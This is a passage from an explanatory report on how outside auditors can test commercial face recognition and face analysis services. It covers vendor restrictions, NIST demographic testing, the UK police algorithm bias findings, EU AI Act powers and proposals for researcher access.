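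Bias in the gender estimates is an unlikely reason for retiring them, because Microsoft had already reduced it. Microsoft recorded a significant improvement to the gender estimate in its changelog for May 2018 and announced it publicly in June. By October 2019 the gap between subgroups had almost disappeared. The gap in age estimates was still wide in 2021, and poor results may have made that feature easier to give up. For gender, Microsoft's argument is closer to the one Raji and colleagues made in 2020, that even a correct label can do harm.

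Microsoft kept its estimates of attributes such as age and expression for what it calls controlled accessibility scenarios, and builds them into products such as Seeing AI, its app for people who are blind or have low vision. The app may still do this to anyone its users point their phones at, but outsiders cannot test the estimates through the public API.

Microsoft has since relaxed part of the retirement. Its *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists only emotion and gender as retired. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and customers with a "responsible use case" can email the face team to ask for them. Microsoft's *Face detection with Image Analysis 3.2*, which covers a related service, still lists all seven as retired. An auditor could now ask for the age estimates, but Microsoft does not say whether it would accept an audit as a responsible use.

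### Microsoft's approval rules

Microsoft's second change in June 2022 was a policy called Limited Access. It applies to identification and verification in the face service, and to celebrity recognition and face identification in related products, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). From 21 June 2022, new customers needed approval to use these features. Existing customers without approval were to lose access on 30 June 2023.

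Only "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team, may apply for access. Microsoft decides whom to approve at its sole discretion and may later ask customers to reverify their information. Applicants must also choose a purpose from an approved list. The six purposes for commercial customers include checking the identity of someone opening an account, controlling entry to a building and searching a video archive for a face. The eight for the public sector include finding missing persons and helping to prosecute or defend a suspect who has already been arrested.

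Neither list includes research or auditing. A university that is a managed customer could apply, but it would have to present its audit as something else or persuade Microsoft to make an exception. Either way, Microsoft would know about the university before the audit began.

Microsoft's *Face API pricing* lists both verification and identification in the free tier, so price is not the obstacle. An auditor might also get access through a software vendor. Since April 2023, vendors have been able to issue access tokens that let their clients use restricted functions without formal approval. The auditor would then need the vendor's cooperation, and the vendor's own access depends on Microsoft.

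Microsoft encourages approved customers to run tests and points them to Fairlearn, an open-source package for measuring differences between groups. They can use it to check verification on their own photographs. Such a test can help a bank avoid a system that fails for some of its customers. But only customers who have already chosen Microsoft's product can run it, and they have little reason to publish a bad result.

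Microsoft still offers face detection without registration, along with attributes such as glasses, blur and head pose. Outsiders can therefore still measure how often its software misses a face, a failure that the *Gender Shades* error rates left out. However, a warning at the top of Microsoft's documentation implies that the whole service is restricted, which may deter some researchers.

The service also rates whether a photograph is good enough for face recognition. Microsoft recommends enrolling people only with pictures rated "high", and it has acknowledged that poor image quality can be more common in some demographic groups. An auditor could compare the ratings across skin types without access to face matching. If darker-skinned women received low ratings more often, they would probably have more trouble enrolling in systems that follow Microsoft's advice.

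Microsoft's changelog up to March 2026 does not mention restoring gender estimates or easing access to matching. Most of the recent entries concern liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or a mask. Microsoft released the finished version in January 2025. In August 2025 it added a trial feature that flags possibly fraudulent sessions, partly by checking IP addresses. Auditors who try to fool the system with photographs could be hard to distinguish from fraudsters.

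### Four forms of restriction

The table compares the restrictions at the four companies.

| Form | Example | Who can still use the system | Who can still test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | IBM's Detect faces; Microsoft's gender estimates | Existing customers for a time, then at most the vendor's own products | Existing customers for a time, then nobody through the API |
| Price set | Kairos's paid plans | Anyone who pays | Anyone who pays |
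| Customers approved one by one | Microsoft's identification and verification | Approved customers and clients to whom a software vendor issues a token | The same customers and clients |
| One class of user barred | Amazon's face comparison | Everyone except police departments in criminal investigations | Anyone with an account, subject to the benchmark and consent terms |

Barring one class of user, as Amazon did with police, does the least damage to outside testing. It also targets a particular harm, which charging a price does not. Its weakness is enforcement, since Amazon decides who counts as a police department and can lift the pause whenever it likes. Individual approval gives the vendor a better idea of what each customer is doing, but Microsoft's version shuts out most independent testers along with the people it is meant to stop. Microsoft could admit auditors by adding auditing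 to its list of purposes and vetting them as it vets banks, although they could no longer test the service without warning.

IBM withdrew its general-purpose face recognition products, while Amazon and Microsoft only restricted access to theirs. Amazon barred police departments from using one feature for one kind of work and kept selling it to other customers. Microsoft barred US police in 2020, and in 2022 began screening everyone else who wanted face matching. Some summaries of this period wrongly state that all three companies halted access. A researcher who relied on one might not try Amazon's service, which is still open to testing.

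### Research on abandoned algorithms

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied how organizations come to abandon algorithms that critics consider harmful. They define abandonment as a decision by those with power over an algorithm to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. They selected 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned against, drawing on research articles, three databases of AI incidents and conversations with experts. They then built a timeline for each algorithm from public sources and looked for recurring kinds of events. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40.

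The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though not always in order. People discover the algorithm or its harm, diagnose the problem, publicize it and talk to the owner. The owner then decides whether to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone. The last phase, which Johnson and colleagues call "death", covers what happens after abandonment, including any attempt to compensate people for past harm.

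Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, and few explained why. Those who did often cited harm. Courts and regulators forced owners to end some of the others, but this took much longer. Lawyers challenging an Idaho formula for allocating home care spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. Owners gave up consumer products faster than systems used on people who might not know about them, and stand-alone tools were easier to drop than tools that other systems depended on.

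Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly for how well the public record covered them, so the figure of 24 out of 40 doesn't measure how often campaigns succeed. They also suspect that shareholders and financial projections influenced some decisions without leaving a public trace. Money appears to have influenced decisions at Kairos in the same way.

They found large audits highly effective and note that many organizations cited *Gender Shades* when later adopting moratoriums on selling or using face recognition. A citation is better evidence of influence than timing alone, but it does not show that the audit caused the decision, particularly in June 2020, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all acted within four days during nationwide protests against police violence.

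IBM removed Detect faces voluntarily and without a public explanation, which is the most common pattern in the study. Microsoft first repaired its gender estimates and later abandoned them, a sequence that Johnson and colleagues also saw often. Kairos's paywall was not abandonment, because the company kept selling the service. Amazon's pause is a borderline case because Amazon still sells face comparison, but Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if even one of several places using it has given it up.

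That counting rule matters because software that some customers abandon often stays in use elsewhere. PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software, kept contracts with dozens of US cities after others had dropped it. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product.

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the company's software for cropping pictures seemed to favor lighter-skinned faces. Twitter stopped using it in May 2021, then published the code and held a competition for outsiders to find further biases in it (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023, *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*). Microsoft, by contrast, still uses its retired estimates in Seeing AI but has closed the API through which outsiders used to test them.

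## Ways to test a face system that has no open API

Without an open API, outsiders have to rely on a government laboratory, a customer that commissions a test, a regulator with legal powers, or whatever finished product they can obtain. It helps to judge these routes by who chooses what to test, whether the test covers the version customers actually run, whether the public sees the results, and whether the vendor can refuse. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the task and the photographs themselves, tested the live services and published the results, all without asking permission.

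### How vendors submit software to NIST

The US standards institute NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. The developer sends in a copy of the software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developer never sees, so the test does not use the vendor's web service. IAPP's *This little known facial recognition accuracy test has big influence* reported that NIST does not ask for source code or training data, so this is also a black-box test.

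The technical rules are in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023), *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*. For the one-to-one test, the developer supplies a compiled library, a file of ready-to-run code with a few functions that NIST's program can call. One function turns a photograph into a template, a block of data in the developer's own format. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The software has about 1.5 seconds to process a photograph and 0.1 milliseconds to compare two templates.

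The test is free and open to any organization worldwide, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, so the price would not have kept Kairos out. The terms for the identification test, in NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), rule out anonymous participation, and NIST publishes every result under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives its software.

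The same agreement lets a developer submit software that it does not sell and no customer uses, so a good result does not guarantee that a bank or a police force has equally good software. NIST also promises not to share a submission without permission, so a researcher with a different question cannot simply borrow the software.

### The 2019 study of 189 algorithms

The gender audits helped to prompt NIST's best-known study of demographic differences, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. The researchers noted that people widely cited two audits of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which neither audit had tested, and they set out to measure whether face recognition showed similar effects. NIST had been reporting demographic differences in one-to-one matching since 2017, on smaller sets of photographs, so Biometric Update's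 *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* overstates the influence of *Gender Shades* when it credits that audit with prompting NIST to launch such assessments.

For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The pictures were US police mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and photographs of travelers at the border. The researchers counted false negatives, in which the software fails to match two pictures of one person, and false positives, in which it matches two different people. For one-to-one comparison, the false match rate of a group is:

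FMR = (pairs of different people who score at or above the threshold) ÷ (all pairs of different people compared)

Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone. If an algorithm scores the faces in one group as more alike than those in another, more pairs of strangers from the first group will exceed the threshold.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the immigration portraits, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were two to five times higher for women than for men. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

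Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that the training photographs matter, as IBM and Kairos had argued about gender classification, although the study did not investigate causes. A few identification algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large gaps are not inevitable.

A small false match rate can still produce many errors when software searches a gallery. If the software simply compares the new photograph with each of N people in turn, the chance that someone who is not in the gallery gets at least one false match is roughly:

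1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a gallery of 10,000 people and a false match rate of one in a million, about 1 per cent of searches would return a stranger. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, about 9.5 per cent would. Some identification software works differently, and NIST advises testing it separately.

Grother and colleagues used only photographs from official processes, not surveillance video or pictures from the internet, on which the differences might be larger or smaller. They also advised system owners to measure accuracy on their own images, because algorithms vary so much. NIST evidently did not regard its test as a substitute for testing the deployed system.

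The program still runs, and in 2023 NIST divided it into separate branches for recognition and analysis. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with figures dated March 2025, gives each one-to-one algorithm's best and worst false match rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Readers can see how many times higher the rate is for the worst-served group than for the best-served. *Gender Shades* had supplied this kind of figure for gender. Developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST suspended testing for a system upgrade in the summer of 2025, but it was still issuing report cards on individual algorithms in November 2026.

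### The four vendors at NIST

Microsoft submitted software to NIST's 2018 identification test and was among the strongest performers. IAPP reported that Amazon and IBM did not take part. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the July 2019 edition of NIST's one-to-one test, covers two algorithms from Megvii but none from Amazon, IBM, Kairos or Microsoft. None of these records contains a submission from IBM or Kairos, but NIST drops older algorithms from later editions, so one edition cannot establish that a company never took part.

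Amazon also stayed out of the 2019 demographic study. Wood, the AWS manager who had disputed the gender retest, said Rekognition uses several models and data processing systems that "cannot be tested in isolation", according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, replied that 99 other developers, including Microsoft, had packaged their software for NIST.

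Wood's explanation has some merit, because if Rekognition's answers depend on several components in Amazon's cloud, a cut-down library would not be what customers use. The same reasoning supports testing through the API, as Raji and Buolamwini had done.

A submission to NIST would not have replaced IBM's Detect faces, because the function did not match faces and NIST has tested face analysis only occasionally. It published a study of age estimation in 2014 and one of gender classification in 2015, three years before *Gender Shades*. The 2014 study used 6 million images, and the best algorithm came within five years of the true age for 67 per cent of people.

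NIST reopened its age estimation test to developers in September 2023, when lawmakers in several countries wanted websites to keep children out. The first report, in 2024, covered six algorithms. By 2025 there were 22, but the list NIST presented that year includes none from Amazon, IBM, Kairos or Microsoft. NIST does not currently test gender classification. It could now measure gaps like the wide ones Raji and colleagues found in Microsoft's and Amazon's age estimates, but only if the companies submitted their software.

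In late 2019, NIST could not have kept IBM's or Kairos's gender estimates open to testing, because it was not running a gender test and both companies could decline to take part in any test it did run.

### The algorithm in the UK's Police National Database

A customer already has a copy of the version in use, which NIST may not get. British police search the Police National Database by comparing a picture of a suspect, for example from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office (2025), specially trained operators in every force use the system. The Home Office and police bodies commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to test the system's algorithm.

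The algorithm was version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Biometric Update reported that Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out. NIST had recorded improvements in Cognitec's newer software, but the police were not using it, so NIST's latest figures would have made their system look better than it was.

NPL measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a candidate above the threshold. The table gives the results at a low threshold, taken from news coverage that the AI Incident Database reposted.

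| Group | False positive identification rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04 |
| Asian | 4.0 |
| Black | 5.5 |
| Black men | 0.4 |
| Black women | 9.9 |

The rate for Asian people was 100 times the rate for white people, and the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. An average over all Black people hides most of the difference between Black women and Black men.

The figure of 5.5 per cent also depends on who was in the test. If it pools men and women, a little over half of the Black people tested were women. If 85 per cent of real searches for Black suspects concerned men, the combined rate would be about 1.8 per cent, still far above the figure for white people. The rates apply only at the low setting, and according to DIGIT, NPL said the algorithm was more likely to return wrong candidates from some groups only in limited circumstances. A candidate is only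 a lead for an operator to check, but the operator's list already contains too many innocent Black women.

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, alongside a consultation on expanding police use of face recognition. It said it had acted on the findings and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. NPL had also tested an algorithm from Idemia, a French company, for a planned national matching service. In 2019, NIST had named Idemia as one of the few developers whose identification software had no detectable difference in false positives. However, a test on a small number of people can find no significant difference even when a real one exists.

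The dispute that followed was mostly about who had known about the bias. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said the ICO had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. She called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Elected police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, also issued a statement on the findings, and members of parliament questioned the government about them on 9 December.

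Days later, Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that the bias had been known for more than a year, citing documents that Liberty Investigates and the Guardian had seen. Police forces had successfully argued for dropping a measure that addressed the bias, because the more accurate setup produced fewer potential suspects.

One would expect this trade-off from raising a threshold. Grother and colleagues point out that some investigators instead set the threshold to zero, so every search returns a fixed number of candidates. The false positive rate is then 100 per cent for every group, and the result depends on the person looking at the list. IBM and Amazon had used a high threshold to defend their products against auditors, while the British forces preferred a low one because it gave them more leads.

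This is the best available evidence on any deployed police system in the UK, and an outside auditor could not have produced it. But the Home Office and the police decided what to test and when to publish. Commissioned tests are becoming common in British policing. NPL tested NEC's software for London's Metropolitan Police in 2023, and Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes a similar test of Corsight's software.

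In late 2019, a shop with a Kairos plan, or an IBM client that still had access to face analysis, could have hired a laboratory in the same way if its contract allowed it. Shops have less reason than a government ministry to publish a bad result, and their customers could not have forced them to.

### Testing through a finished product

Outsiders can sometimes test a model through the product that contains it. Li and colleagues describe how Twitter users tested the company's picture-cropping software in September 2020. They posted tall images with Barack Obama's face at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other and a large blank space between, so that the preview could show only one of them. The preview favored McConnell. The users then swapped the positions to rule out that the software was just selecting whichever face was at the top.

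The test needed no API because anyone could post a picture and see the result, and Twitter could not easily prevent this while the feature was running. To test Kairos's shop camera this way in late 2019, an auditor would have had to buy one and show it many photographs or volunteers. To test IBM's service, the auditor would first have had to find an app that still used Detect faces, and the app's own settings could have affected the results.

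### What the law lets authorities demand

In December 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a law that would require face recognition companies to "enable third parties to test these services for accuracy and for unfair bias", IAPP reported. Microsoft now decides who may use its face matching. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, creates strong powers of access but gives them to public authorities.

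The Act's main powers apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can obtain a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, through an API or other remote access where appropriate. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

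Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation the Act requires. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether someone's rights have been violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organize a technical test of the system. A provider cannot lawfully avoid such a test by closing its public API.

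Independent researchers have no comparable right. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, so a researcher could submit evidence in the hope of an official test. But the authority has to protect trade secrets, and the researcher might never see the detailed results.

The Act might not have covered gender classification, the function that the auditors tested in 2017. It treats remote identification as high-risk but excludes verification that only confirms a person's claimed identity. It also covers software that sorts people by "sensitive or protected attributes". A recital links that phrase to the special categories of EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin but not sex or age, so lawyers could argue about whether a gender estimate counts.

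The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for stand-alone systems, including remote identification, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Either date is years too late to test the software that some IBM clients apparently kept until 2020. If the Act's powers had existed then and covered gender estimates, a European authority could have tested that software wherever clients in the EU used it, as well as Kairos's on-premises version.

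The table compares the existing routes.

| Route | Who chooses the test | Deployed version? | Public results? | Can the vendor refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | NIST | Not necessarily | Yes, under the vendor's name | Yes, by not submitting |
| Test commissioned by a customer | The customer | Yes, if the customer supplies its copy | If the customer publishes them | Possibly, through the contract |
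| Finished product | The outsider | Yes, as part of the product | If the outsider publishes them | Not easily while the product is available |
| AI Act powers | A public authority | Yes | Not necessarily | Not lawfully, for a system the powers cover |

### Proposals for outside auditors

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (*Outsider Oversight*, 2022) propose building institutions to support third-party audits, so that auditors don't each have to get access on their own. They draw on finance, environmental protection and health, where regulators have long had to decide who may audit, what auditors may see and what happens after a bad result. They suggest an oversight board that would accredit auditors and help them get access. Accreditation would address vendors' reasonable worry that anyone could claim to be a researcher. But if the board set its requirements too high, it could exclude people like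 Buolamwini, who was a graduate student when she began.

In 2019, IBM could have turned away an accredited auditor as easily as anyone else unless a law required it to cooperate. With such a law, an auditor could have tested the face analysis that IBM's existing clients kept after September 2019. At Kairos, accreditation would mainly have let auditors test the on-premises version, since a paid plan was enough to test the web service.

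In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that the company alone would not decide who qualified. The paper is about generative AI, but Raji and Buolamwini had warned of similar legal risks in auditing face analysis.

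*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, adds a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send reports to every company a flaw may affect. A shared system would have suited the gender audits, because several vendors had the same weakness and the vendors Buolamwini and Gebru notified in 2017 did not include Amazon or Kairos.

A safe harbor, or a promise not to punish testing, would not have kept Detect faces testable after IBM removed it. At Kairos, it would have protected auditors who bought a plan, but they would still have had to pay for the plan. Free or discounted research accounts would have addressed this at little cost. Kairos could have given each approved researcher enough calls to run the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and still charged commercial developers. Schwemmer might then have kept maintaining his package.

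*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings (white-box access) and the data, code and documentation behind it. An auditor who sees only outputs can miss failures that the chosen inputs do not trigger, and has little evidence about what causes the failures that do appear. To protect trade secrets, developers could have auditors work on their premises or through a special API that exposes more than the public one.

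The gender audits support only part of this argument. With black-box access, auditors could expose IBM's errors and challenge its later figures. They could not determine whether the training photographs had caused the errors, which mattered a great deal once IBM had collected a million Flickr pictures to fix the problem. An auditor with access to IBM's training data and model could have examined this before the company published the dataset.

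White-box access would have let outsiders keep testing both systems in late 2019, and in more depth than before, but only if IBM and Kairos had agreed to it or a law had compelled them. It requires far more from a vendor than an open API does. Selling test calls would have been much easier for a small company like Kairos to accept, and would have been enough for someone who only wanted to know whether the company's error rate had fallen.
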